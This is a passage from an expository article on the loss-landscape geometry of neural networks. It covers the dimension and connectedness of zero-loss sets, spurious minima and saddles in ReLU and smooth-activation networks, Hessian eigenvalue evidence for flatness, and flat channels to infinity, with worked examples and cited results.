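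More outputs reduce the dimension of the zero-loss set. With 10 outputs instead of one, the network would have 2,110 parameters, but 200 examples would impose 2,000 equations. That leaves 110 dimensions, 100 of which come from rescaling.

Some flat directions come from the output layer. With 50 examples and 100 hidden neurons, the neurons' values and a constant 1 for the output bias form a matrix with 50 rows and 101 columns. The outgoing weights and output bias multiply this matrix, so at least 51 independent changes to them leave all the training outputs the same. From any point in weight space, the loss is constant along the straight lines in these directions, whatever the activation function. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proves that a network with any continuous activation has no isolated local minima if every hidden layer is wider than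 the number of examples. This includes wide tanh networks, which lack the rescaling symmetry.

### ReLU networks, region by region

In a ReLU network, the weight settings that turn on the same neurons for each training example form an activation region. Inside a region, the training outputs are polynomials in the weights, so they are smooth and Cooper's argument applies. So for almost all labels, the part of the zero-loss set inside each region is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension d − bn. These surfaces can join at kinks on the boundaries between regions.

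The Jacobian also says something about minima with positive loss. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr/n, where r is the vector of errors. If J has rank n, Jᵀr can be zero only when r is zero, so every critical point in such a region fits the data exactly. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, use this fact to show that most regions have no spurious minima. Their conditions for networks with d₀ inputs and one output are:

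| Network | Width condition | Result for all but a fraction ε of regions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases | at least n/d₀, and at least of order log(n/(εd₀)) | every differentiable critical point is a global minimum |
| One hidden layer with biases, one input | at least 2n·ln(n/ε) | every critical point is a global minimum, including those at kinks |
| One hidden layer with biases, one input | at least 2n·ln(2n/ε) neurons with positive outgoing weights and as many with negative ones | the region contains a flat set of zero-loss minima |
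| Several hidden layers | of order log n, except the last hidden layer, which needs slightly more than n | J has rank n |

The results for one hidden layer assume nonzero outgoing weights. In the third row, the outgoing weights are held fixed, and the flat set has n fewer dimensions than the space of incoming weights and biases.

With one input, each neuron is on for all the examples on one side of its kink, so a neuron has only 2n possible on–off patterns. J has full rank if the neurons cover enough different patterns. If each neuron's pattern is random, covering them is the coupon collector's problem, which is where the logarithm comes from. For 200 examples and ε = 0.01, the second row requires about 3,960 neurons and the third about 8,480. The first row's requirement is much weaker, because n/d₀ is only 20 with 10 inputs.

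However, the first row counts all conceivable on–off patterns, and many of them are impossible when there are more examples than input dimensions, so the fraction of actual regions without spurious minima could be smaller. Regions also differ in size. Karhadkar and colleagues address both problems by bounding volume instead of counting regions. If the training inputs are sufficiently spread out, random Gaussian weights give a full-rank Jacobian with high probability once the width is a large enough multiple of n/d₀, plus a logarithmic term. In their experiments on random data, with 100 random weight settings for each network size, the width needed for full rank grew roughly in proportion to n, and more slowly for larger d₀. When d₀ grew in proportion to n, the required width stayed constant.

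These results describe typical weights. Training could still move the weights from a good region into one of the rare bad ones.

### When the set is larger than the count

If J has constant rank r < n near a zero-loss point, the zero-loss set there has dimension d − r, which is more than d − n. Cooper's theorem implies that almost no choice of labels allows this. Real labels could still be exceptions, because many examples share a label and a simple rule may generate all the labels.

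J can have low rank because the network discards differences between examples. Each row of J is the gradient of the output on one example. Suppose a hidden layer produces identical values for m examples. The later layers then receive the same input for all m, so the gradients agree on the later weights and can differ only on the p earlier weights. The m gradients therefore span at most p + 1 dimensions. If m > p + 1, they are linearly dependent, and some of the equations are redundant to first order.

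A ReLU that is off has a stronger effect, because it also blocks the gradient from reaching the weights before it. Take the seven-parameter network from the previous section,

ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g),

where d is now a bias. Train it on inputs 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 with labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Five equations in seven unknowns would usually leave two dimensions. But consider the solution with a = b = e = −1, c = f = 1 and d = g = −1.5, which computes ReLU(x − 3) on these inputs. The output ReLU is off for the first three examples, so their gradients are zero. J has rank 2, and the flat set has five dimensions. Small changes to the weights keep the output ReLU off for these examples, so only the last two examples constrain the weights. If we change one of the zero labels to 0.01, this solution no longer fits.

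J can have low rank even when the hidden layer preserves all the information in the inputs. This can happen when all 100 neurons in the example network are on for all 200 examples. The network's output on these examples is then a single linear function of the inputs, with only 11 coefficients, so J has rank at most 11. If the labels are also a linear function of the inputs, the zero-loss weights with every neuron on form a flat set of at least 1,190 dimensions, instead of 1,001.

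### Is the set in one piece?

A 1,001-dimensional surface may still consist of separate pieces. For example, there may be no zero-loss path between a solution and its reordered copies.

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) derives the full set of global minima for a network with one input, m ReLU neurons without biases and one output. This network computes one straight line through the origin for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. The neurons with positive incoming weights determine the first slope, and those with negative incoming weights determine the second. Minimising the squared error fixes only these two slopes, so the global minima form a set of dimension 2m − 2, however many examples there are.

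With two neurons, the set has exactly two pieces, because each slope needs its own neuron and there are two ways to assign them. To switch slopes, a neuron would have to pass through an incoming weight of zero, where it contributes nothing and the network loses one of the slopes. With three or more neurons, a spare neuron can produce that slope first, so the set is connected. Adding a penalty on the squared weights removes m dimensions, one for each rescaling direction, but the set stays connected for wide enough networks.

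Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that a spare neuron has the same effect much more generally. Suppose r is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can fit the data exactly, and the solution is unique up to reordering. At width r there are r! separate solutions. At width r + 1, a solution can have a spare neuron with zero outgoing weights, which can swap roles with any other neuron as follows:

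1. Move the spare neuron's incoming weights until they match the other neuron's. The output stays the same because the spare neuron's outgoing weights are zero.
2. Transfer the other neuron's outgoing weights to the spare neuron, keeping their sum constant.
3. The other neuron now has zero outgoing weights and is the new spare, so its incoming weights are free to move.

Repeating this reaches every ordering of the neurons, so one extra neuron connects all r! solutions. In a deeper network, one extra neuron in each hidden layer is enough.

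The joined set is a union of flat subspaces. For r = 2 and width 3 there are 12 subspaces. In six of them, one neuron has zero outgoing weights, and in the other six, two neurons have the same incoming weights. For r = 3 and width 4 there are 24 of the first kind and 36 of the second, for a total of 60. With one extra neuron the total is (r + 2)!/2.

The swap works for any activation function, but the count leaves out ReLU because rescaling would add more directions of equal loss. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) finds a similar transition for ReLU networks that learn only their incoming weights. When the network has as many neurons, n, as the network that generated the labels, the loss has exactly n! isolated global minima. In wider networks, the global minima form a continuous set.

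Şimşek and colleagues' construction covers only weights that compute the same function as the smallest network. With a finite training set, other functions usually fit the data too, so the zero-loss set may contain further pieces. They rule out further pieces only for certain smooth activations and infinitely many examples that cover the whole input space.

Duplicating neurons also turns each critical point of a network too narrow to fit the data into many flat sets of critical points with positive loss. If r = 30, each critical point at width 29 produces about 6.6 of these sets at width 31 for every subspace of global minima. At much larger widths, the subspaces of global minima outnumber these sets. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starts on data generated by a four-neuron network. Only some of the runs reached a global minimum at width 5, but all of them did at width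 45.

### A width that guarantees connectedness

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves that the zero-loss set is connected in sufficiently wide networks, with no assumption about how the labels arose. If every hidden layer of a ReLU network has at least 2n neurons, the weights with loss at most α form a connected set for any α. With squared error, the zero-loss set is the case α = 0. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero, only the first hidden layer needs 2n neurons, as long as each later layer is narrower than the one before it.

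For one hidden layer, the argument is similar to swapping a spare neuron. The output is linear in the outgoing weights, so if two sets of outgoing weights both fit the data for the same incoming weights, any mixture of them also fits. Starting from one solution, we can move along a zero-loss path to a solution that uses only n neurons, then give the other n neurons the incoming weights of the second solution's active neurons. We then shift the outgoing weights onto those neurons. The neurons may still need reordering, which the free neurons make possible.

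The 100-neuron example network meets this condition for up to 50 examples. With 200 examples it would need 400 neurons, although the zero-loss set already has 1,001 dimensions at width 100. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) gives a lower threshold for networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on the squared weights. For these networks, the global minima are connected once the width reaches n + 1, and sometimes at smaller widths.

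Some condition of this kind is necessary. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, construct an overparameterised ReLU network with one hidden layer in which some global minima have no low-loss path between them. Connectedness alone also doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. Nguyen gives an example of a function with connected sublevel sets on which gradient flow diverges to infinity while the loss approaches a value above the lowest possible.

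### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Theorems about the whole zero-loss set may hold only for networks wider than those in use, so researchers have also looked for paths between individual trained networks. In 2018, two groups, led by Garipov and Draxler, found that networks trained from different random starts could be joined by simple paths, some with only two straight segments, along which the loss hardly changed. This is known as mode connectivity. It was surprising because the loss often rises steeply along the straight line between two trained networks.

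Spare capacity can explain low-loss paths between trained networks. Suppose we can remove half the neurons in every layer of each of two networks and rescale the rest without raising either network's loss by more than ε. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that a path then connects the two networks along which the loss never exceeds the larger of their losses by more than ε. The proof gradually removes the unneeded half of each network, reorders the neurons so that the remaining halves don't overlap, and interpolates between them.

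Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, study how simple the zero-loss paths between minima can be. In their theoretical setting, the labels come from M ReLU neurons pointing in perpendicular directions, and the trained network has m neurons with all outgoing weights equal to 1. At a global minimum, each trained neuron is either zero or a positive multiple of one of the M target neurons. The straight line between two minima has zero loss exactly when, for every i, the i-th neurons of the two minima are multiples of the same target neuron or at least one of them is zero. In a wide network, many intermediate minima can satisfy this condition with both endpoints. For M = 4 and m = 100, a two-segment zero-loss path connects two randomly chosen minima with probability at least 98.9%.

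They then trained five networks in each of four settings and searched for a single "centre" with low loss on the straight line to each network. The table shows the highest training loss on the path between two networks, averaged over all ten pairs.

| Network and images | Straight line | Through the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 1.25 | 0.0011 |
| VGG16, handwritten digits | 16.91 | 0.00003 |
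| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.21 | 0.005 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.28 | 0.010 |

In a related test on pairs of networks, the paths through a centre were only 0.1% to 5.1% longer than the straight line between the two networks. The loss on these paths is small but not zero, so the experiments don't show that the trained networks belong to one flat set.

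## Can a flat set of minima have a poor loss?

A flat set of minima can have a poor loss. In the one-neuron network, the half-plane of negative w is such a set, with a loss of ½. Larger networks also have flat sets of spurious minima. Inactive neurons cause many of them, and copies of a single neuron cause others, some of which remain however wide the network is.

### When every neuron is off

Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2021), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, classify all the critical points of the loss for a network that learns a straight line αx + β on an interval, where α is not zero. The network has one input, one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons with biases, and one output. The loss is the integral of the squared error over the interval, which is equivalent to having infinitely many training examples. One neuron that is active across the whole interval can fit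 the line exactly, so the lowest loss is zero.

Spurious minima exist at every width. In all of them, no neuron contributes anything inside the interval, and the output bias equals the average of the target. If the target is x on the interval from 0 to 1, the network outputs ½ everywhere and the loss is 1/12.

A neuron's kink may also lie exactly at an end of the interval, where a tiny change can switch the neuron on. The point is still a minimum if switching it on makes the fit worse. With the target x, the constant output ½ is too high near 0, so a neuron about to switch on there must have a positive outgoing weight for the point to be a minimum. If the weight were negative, switching the neuron on would improve the fit, and the point would be a saddle.

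These minima form one connected set. All three parameters of an inactive neuron are free to change and only the output bias c must stay fixed, so the set has 3N dimensions in a parameter space of 3N + 1. With 100 neurons, it has 300 dimensions in a space of 301. Near a point where every neuron is off, the loss for the target x is 1/12 + (c − ½)², so it rises only if c changes.

Training seldom starts with every neuron off. If a neuron's incoming weight and bias are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the neuron is off on the whole interval from 0 to 1 with probability 3/8. The chance that all neurons are off is about 1 in 18,000 for 10 neurons and about 10⁻⁴³ for 100. Leaky ReLU removes these minima because its neurons have no off state. Cheridito and colleagues prove that a leaky ReLU network learning a straight line has no spurious minima.

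### Flat regions and kinks under the hinge loss

The hinge loss is a loss for classification with labels y = 1 and y = −1. It equals max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so it is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. For the one-neuron network with a single example at x = 1, labelled 1, the weights fall into three regions:

- For w ≤ 0 the output is zero and the loss is 1.
- For w > 0 and aw < 1 the loss is 1 − aw. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so no point here is a minimum.
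- For w > 0 and aw ≥ 1 the loss is zero.

With squared error, the zero-loss weights formed a curve. Here they fill a two-dimensional region.

*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* proves that this pattern is general. The proof divides weight space into cells like the activation regions of the previous section, except that each hinge term must also stay on or off within a cell. Inside a cell, the loss is linear in each weight when the others are fixed. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are therefore zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero, and if any is positive, another must be negative. A function with this property is called harmonic, and it has no local minimum inside a region unless it is constant there. So every local minimum lies either in a cell where the loss is constant or at a kink between cells. This holds for fully connected and convolutional networks of any depth, with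 ReLU or leaky ReLU.

A minimum at a kink that doesn't border a constant cell always has positive loss. Suppose the one-neuron network has three examples at x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled −1. For w > 0 and p = aw, the average loss is (3 − p)/3 when p is between −1 and 1, and (1 + p)/3 when p is larger. The minimum is 2/3, at p = 1. The paper calls such minima sharp because the loss rises with nonzero slope on both sides of the kink. They are not strict, because they again form the hyperbola aw = 1, and rescaling moves the weights along it.

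In a fully connected leaky ReLU network, the loss in a constant cell is zero for all but exceptional training data, but in a ReLU network it can be positive. For example, a network might have two ReLU neurons without biases and two training examples, x = 1 labelled 1 and x = −1 labelled −1. If the incoming weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ is greater than 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the outgoing weights, the network fits the first example and outputs zero on the second. The average loss is ½ throughout this four-dimensional region, although the network could fit both examples if one neuron had negative incoming and outgoing weights.

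This is the only way to get stuck in the simplest case, with one hidden ReLU layer and two classes that a straight boundary can separate. For that case, the paper proves that at any critical point, an example with positive loss is on the off side (or at the kink) of every neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight. Unlike in the straight-line problem, the neurons may still fit most of the data well and miss the rest. The result fails with three or more classes, where a critical point can have badly fitted examples that activate such neurons.

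### Copying a neuron

Spurious minima can also occur when every neuron is active. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 how a critical point of a narrow network becomes a line of critical points in a wider one. The derivation is short for a network with one hidden layer, one output, squared error and a smooth activation σ such as tanh.

Let rᵢ be the error on example i, and define

G(u) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ σ(u·xᵢ).

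This measures how strongly the errors correlate with the output of a neuron whose incoming weights are u. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is G(w), and the derivative with respect to w is a∇G(w). So at a critical point with a ≠ 0, G(w) and ∇G(w) are both zero.

We can replace this neuron with two copies that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a. The network computes the same function for every λ, so the errors and G don't change. The derivatives for the copies are multiples of G(w) and ∇G(w), so they are still zero. Varying λ gives a line of critical points with equal loss.

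To find out whether these points are minima, move the incoming weights of the first copy by (1 − λ)ε and those of the second by −λε. The two effects on the output cancel to first order, and what remains changes the loss by

½λ(1 − λ) εᵀMε, where M = a∇²G(w).

No single neuron can make this movement, so the narrow network gives no information about it. Suppose the Hessian at the original point has only positive eigenvalues. The sign of λ(1 − λ) and the eigenvalues of M then settle the matter:

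| Eigenvalues of M | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | minima | saddles |
| all negative | saddles | minima |
| some of each | saddles | saddles |

At λ = 0 and λ = 1, one copy has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change without changing the loss. If M is not zero, there are weights u arbitrarily close to w with G(u) ≠ 0. Setting that copy's incoming weights to u and giving it a small outgoing weight of the right sign lowers the loss, so both points are saddles.

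Both signs of M occur in practice. Take a single tanh neuron without a bias, and inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the labels are about 0.750, 1.004 and 0.965, the network has a minimum near w = a = 1 with a loss of about 0.0004, and M is positive. Duplicating the neuron gives a segment of minima, with a saddle at each end. If the labels are about 0.773, 0.924 and 1.025, every error changes sign, so M becomes negative. The same segment then consists of saddles, and the minima lie beyond its ends, where the copies have outgoing weights of opposite sign. (Some duplication lines also have long, almost flat channels beside them, which the next section covers.)

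ReLU networks trained on finitely many examples behave differently. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any example, the outputs are linear in the products aⱼwⱼ, so the squared error is convex in these products. If every outgoing weight is nonzero, small changes to the weights can produce any small change in the products. A critical point away from the kinks then minimizes this convex function, so it is a local minimum of the loss. Every point on the duplication line of such a minimum is therefore also a minimum.

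Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, extend this to kinks. They call a point stationary if the loss doesn't fall to first order in any direction. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, they prove that a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no "escape neuron". An escape neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, and turning its incoming weights in some direction would let a small outgoing weight reduce the loss.

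### What extra width removes

A wider network with three tanh neurons can fit the three examples exactly, but it can still have spurious minima for the first set of labels. For example, three copies of the original neuron form a spurious minimum if their outgoing weights are positive and add up to the original outgoing weight a. These minima form a triangle. On its edges, one copy has an outgoing weight of zero and there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close by, so no barrier of higher loss surrounds the minima.

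Li and colleagues prove more generally that a fully connected network has no spurious set-wise strict minima if its last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The result holds for any continuous activation, provided the inputs are distinct and nonzero and the loss is convex in the outputs. It rules out bounded sets of equally bad weights surrounded by higher loss, but not non-strict spurious minima like those in the triangle.

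The proof uses the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. If the values of this layer on the n examples form a matrix of rank n, some outgoing weights fit the data exactly. Since the loss is convex in the outgoing weights, it falls steadily along the straight line to them. If the rank is lower, as it is when neurons are copies of each other, a tiny change to the earlier weights can raise it to n for certain smooth activations. Li and colleagues then approximate other activations, including ReLU, by smooth ones. There are still no bad pockets for these activations, but a descending path may no longer be guaranteed.

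For the smooth activations, a strictly descending path to the lowest loss therefore starts arbitrarily close to any spurious minimum, but it can be very long. Li and colleagues give the example (1 − uv²)², which has a non-strict spurious minimum at (u, v) = (−1, 0) with a loss of 1. If v changes from 0 to 0.01, the loss falls to zero as u increases, but u has to reach 10,000. Similarly, if the incoming weights of copied neurons differ only slightly, the network needs very large outgoing weights to use the difference.

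Gradient descent does not search for such a path. Near a minimum with the Morse–Bott property, the negative gradient points back towards the flat set, so small steps return the weights to it. Larger steps can be unstable there, so the weights may leave the set without following such a path.

Narrow networks can have a bounded set of equal-loss weights that is surrounded by higher loss but is still worse than the global minimum, called a spurious set-wise strict minimum. Li and colleagues show that one neuron with a smooth activation such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, has such a set for some labels whenever there are at least three examples. With a shifted ReLU such as max(0, t − 1), these sets can occur with up to (n − 1)/2 neurons, where n is the number of examples.

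Ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no bounded set-wise strict minima at any width, because their weights can be rescaled along an unbounded curve without changing the loss. The absence of such minima therefore does not indicate whether a ReLU network is easy to train. Nguyen's theorem from the previous section is more informative because it implies that wide enough networks have a path from any weights to a zero-loss solution along which the loss never increases. However, the path can start with a stretch of constant loss, where the gradient is zero and so provides no direction to follow.

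Both width conditions grow with the number of examples. If the loss averages over infinitely many inputs, no finite width satisfies either of them.

### A bad minimum at every width

In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a spurious minimum can persist at every width when the data are unlimited. Their inputs are two-dimensional and normally distributed. The labels come from a fixed "teacher" network, the three-neuron target from the section on rescaling, with directions at 0°, 150° and 240°. The "student" network being trained has the same form, with three or more neurons.

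With three neurons, the student has a spurious minimum at approximately these values:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1.000 | 1.391 | 0.604 |
| Direction | 319.9° | 190.1° | 65.4° |

None of the student's directions matches any of the teacher's. The loss at this minimum is about 0.0042, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero. The minimum is therefore spurious, but its loss is poor only compared with the zero loss of an exact fit.

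The proof uses exact arithmetic on a small box around the approximate position, extending 1/50,000 in each direction. The smallest curvature of the rescaled loss is at least 1/16 everywhere in the box, and the gradient at the centre is below 10⁻⁹. These bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on the surface of the box than at its centre, and that the box contains exactly one minimum, which is strict. The loss at this minimum can't be zero, because the teacher's output has a kink along the line perpendicular to 0°, and no student neuron in the box has its kink there. Lean, a proof-checking language, verifies every step, including the arithmetic.

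Wider students also have this minimum, because a neuron can be copied. For this problem the counterpart of M is positive at the third neuron, so that neuron can be split into any number of copies with positive masses. If the copies move slightly apart, replacing them with one neuron at their average angle never increases the loss. The merged network has three neurons and is close to the original minimum, so its loss, and therefore the wider student's, is at least as high as the loss there.

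In mass–direction coordinates, the minimum is strict at width three and flat at every larger width. At width 100, for example, 98 copies of one neuron share a total mass of 0.604, so the flat set has 97 dimensions. Rescaling adds another 100 dimensions in the raw weights.

Extra student neurons add few new directions to such solutions. In two dimensions, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a critical point with only positive student masses has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. At such a point, a 1,000-neuron student of this three-neuron teacher has at most six distinct directions.

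### Removing it with a skip connection

A linear skip connection adds a learned linear function of the input, b·x, directly to the network's output. It removes the bad minimum because of the identity ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, which separates each neuron into a symmetric part and a linear part. Without the skip, the loss is the sum of two terms:

- the loss of a network whose neurons compute ½|z|;
- one eighth of the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's sums of mass times direction.

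The skip connection can supply any missing linear part, so it eliminates the second term. This term makes up only about 3% of the loss at the bad minimum, but removing it lets the neurons improve the rest of the fit by moving.

In the ½|z| network, copying a neuron also no longer traps training at a spurious minimum. The counterpart of M is negative at every neuron of a candidate spurious minimum, so two copies with positive masses can always lower the loss by moving apart. A counting argument then shows that a spurious minimum would need exactly as many student neurons as teacher neurons, with student and teacher directions alternating around the circle. For that case, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss curves downward.

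Their theorem says that every local minimum with non-negative student masses has zero loss if

- the inputs are normally distributed and the loss averages over all of them;
- the teacher's masses are all positive and its directions lie in one plane, though the input may have more dimensions;
- the student has a skip connection and at least as many neurons as the teacher.

They conjecture that the directions needn't lie in one plane. With finite data the guarantee is weaker because it covers only minima that are the lowest points within some fixed radius, and the required quality of the sample depends on that radius. Minima that are lowest only within a smaller radius could remain. The theorem also leaves open whether spurious minima with negative student masses exist, and whether gradient descent converges.

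### Flat sets of saddles

Saddles can also form flat sets. In the straight-line problem of Cheridito and colleagues, a network that isn't stuck at the constant ½ can still stall at a zigzag approximation of the target. For the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, two neurons with kinks at 1/3 and 2/3 can produce slopes of 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. This is a saddle with a loss of 1/972, and it belongs to a two-dimensional flat set because the two neurons can be rescaled without changing the loss. With four kinks, the loss at such a saddle is 1/7,500. The saddles of a given network can have only finitely many loss values, one for each even number of kinks.

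The saddles from the first section, which Tinaz and colleagues found for two ReLU neurons learning a linear function a·x, are harder to detect. At these saddles, both neurons point along a, and the loss is ‖a‖²/4, half that of a network that outputs zero.

The loss can still be decreased, but the Hessian doesn't show this. Adding the same small vector, perpendicular to a, to both neurons' strength-times-direction vectors tilts their boundaries between on and off. The difference between the neurons' outputs is unchanged wherever both are on, so the network's output changes only on a thin wedge of inputs near those boundaries. The probability that an input lands in the wedge is proportional to the tilt, and the squared errors there are proportional to the square of the tilt. The loss therefore falls only in proportion to the cube of the tilt.

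On a finite training set, a thin enough wedge contains no examples. Small weight changes then can't reduce the error on the examples for which both neurons are inactive, and the network already fits the other examples perfectly. The same weights are now spurious minima, and infinitely many of them form a flat set. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' result that, for one hidden layer, one output and finite data, any stationary point that isn't a minimum has a direction in which the loss falls with the square of the distance. In such networks, saddles whose descent is only cubic can therefore occur only with infinitely many inputs.

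Gradient descent still avoids these points when it starts from small random weights with the correct output signs. Tinaz and colleagues prove this for training that reuses the same finite set of examples at every step, where the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension. At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so the error is close to −a·x. For normally distributed inputs, this pushes the neuron with the positive output weight towards a and the other towards −a. The neurons therefore turn in opposite directions, whereas at the bad points both point the same way.

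After they align, both layers grow. The distance to the solution then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, called a linear rate. The time before this fast phase begins increases only logarithmically as the starting weights get smaller.

Larger starting weights can prevent this. In one run with output weights of 1 and −1, the neurons started near 1.5a and gradient descent ended at one of the saddles. In experiments with 100 inputs and random output weights, two neurons got stuck only if both output weights had the same sign, which happens half the time. With four neurons, all the signs agree in only one case out of eight, and with 100 neurons almost never. Runs with more than two neurons typically reached a global minimum.

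## Are the flat regions that training reaches exactly flat?

Some flat directions, such as those from rescaling, are provably flat. For others, the only evidence is a training run that seems to have stopped, and in a finite run it is hard to distinguish a zero slope from a very small one. For example, the loss 1/x² for positive x has no minimum, because it keeps falling as x grows. But at x = 100 the slope is only −0.000002, and a million gradient descent steps of size 0.1 move x from 100 to about 100.2. The loss falls from 0.0001 to 0.0000996, which would look level on a typical plot.

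### What near-zero eigenvalues show

The usual evidence for flatness is the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In work published from 2016 on, Levent Sagun and colleagues found that most of these eigenvalues cluster near zero in small trained networks, while a few, roughly one per class, are much larger. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues reported a similar pattern for a wider range of networks. *Local properties of neural networks through the lens of layer-wise Hessians* (2025) takes such a cluster as a sign of plateaus where the loss is constant.

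Many near-zero Hessian eigenvalues don't by themselves show that training has reached an exactly flat region. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, proves that nearly all the eigenvalues of a wide three-layer ReLU network are close to zero even at random starting weights, which are not a minimum. The cluster near zero also persists when the examples far outnumber the weights, so the number of weights minus the number of examples, d − n, can't fully explain it. In a regression example, some clusters of the trained network's eigenvalues are close to zero but positive.

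Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, attribute most small eigenvalues to symmetries that ReLU almost preserves. They start from a linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, whose exact symmetries give 400 flat directions. They then gradually make the activation nonlinear by multiplying negative inputs by 1 − δ, so that δ = 0 is linear and δ = 1 is ReLU. This activation equals (1 − δ/2)t + (δ/2)|t|. Moving along one of the linear network's flat directions changes the outputs only through the second term, so the change is proportional to δ. At an exact fit, the curvature is the average squared change in the outputs, so it grows as δ², except along the 20 rescaling directions, which stay exactly flat.

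| Eigenvalues at the global minimum | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 63 |
| Small but positive | 0 | 377 |
| Exactly zero | 400 | 20 |

The 60 in the first column is also the maximum that *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) gives for a linear network of this shape. In the ReLU network, 397 eigenvalues are small, but only 20 of them correspond to directions along a flat set.

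Kühn and Rosenow then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the ReLUs from the trained network leaves a linear network with only 900 directions of substantial curvature, once the images are suitably rescaled. As this predicts, the eigenvectors of the ReLU network's 900 largest eigenvalues, apart from nine outliers, were almost perpendicular to the linear network's flat or nearly flat directions, and the remaining eigenvectors lay almost entirely within those directions. Yet the known symmetries guarantee only 384 exactly flat directions. Rescaling gives 256, one per hidden neuron. Cross-entropy gives another 128, one per neuron in the second hidden layer, because adding the same amount to all ten of a neuron's output weights leaves the loss unchanged.

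Conversely, if training stops short of the minimum, the Hessian may have no zero eigenvalues even where the loss is exactly constant along a curve. In the one-neuron network at w = a = √0.9, the loss is constant along the curve aw = 0.9, but the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1. The curve bends, so a straight step along its tangent leaves it and changes the loss.

With ReLU, the Hessian that software computes can miss real curvature. Software usually differentiates the loss twice on each example and averages the results. ReLU(x − w) has zero second derivative in w wherever one exists, so this average is zero. But the slope jumps whenever w passes an example, and over many examples these jumps add up to curvature. Arjevani shows that for normally distributed x, the average of ReLU(x − w) has a second derivative of about 0.40 at w = 0. Arjevani therefore checks the calculations against finite differences,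 which compare the loss at nearby weights.

### Channels to infinity

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found regions that look like flat sets of minima but contain no minimum. In these regions, two neurons' incoming weights converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling as this happens, but extremely slowly.

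They trained 4,420 networks from ordinary random starting weights, with 2 to 16 inputs and 2 to 16 hidden neurons, and some with two or three hidden layers of four neurons. All had biases, and most used softplus or erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The targets were a logarithmic version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, and random functions of four degrees of bumpiness. Training followed gradient flow with an accurate differential equation solver, using all the data at every step. A run counted as ending in a channel if

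- the norm of all the weights exceeded 1,000;
- the incoming weights of two neurons pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance below 0.001;
- more than 90% of each late update lay in the weights of the neurons forming the channel.

A run that had only just entered a channel would fail the first test, so these criteria are more likely to miss channels than to produce false positives. A substantial share of runs still ended in channels on every data set, and the share was larger for bumpier targets. Training losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. In networks with three hidden layers, channels formed in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once, and some involved three or more neurons.

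Channels run parallel to the duplication lines described in the previous section, but not necessarily close to them. In one experiment, Martinelli and colleagues took a minimum of a three-neuron network, duplicated a neuron, and nudged the weights off the resulting line of saddles. The weights then reached either an ordinary minimum or a channel, depending on the direction of the nudge.

### Why the pair becomes a gated linear unit

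The outgoing weights can diverge without the output diverging because the two neurons nearly cancel. Call their incoming weights, with the biases included as before, w₁ and w₂ and their outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. Let w be the midpoint of w₁ and w₂, ε half the distance between them, and Δ the unit vector from w₂ towards w₁. Then

w₁ = w + εΔ and w₂ = w − εΔ.

Now define c = a₁ + a₂ and q = ε(a₁ − a₂). The outgoing weights are c/2 + q/(2ε) and c/2 − q/(2ε), and the pair's output is

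(c/2)[σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x)] + q[σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x)]/(2ε).

Let ε shrink to zero with c, q, w and Δ fixed. Both terms in the first bracket tend to σ(w·x). The second part is a difference quotient, so it tends to a derivative. The limit is

cσ(w·x) + q(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

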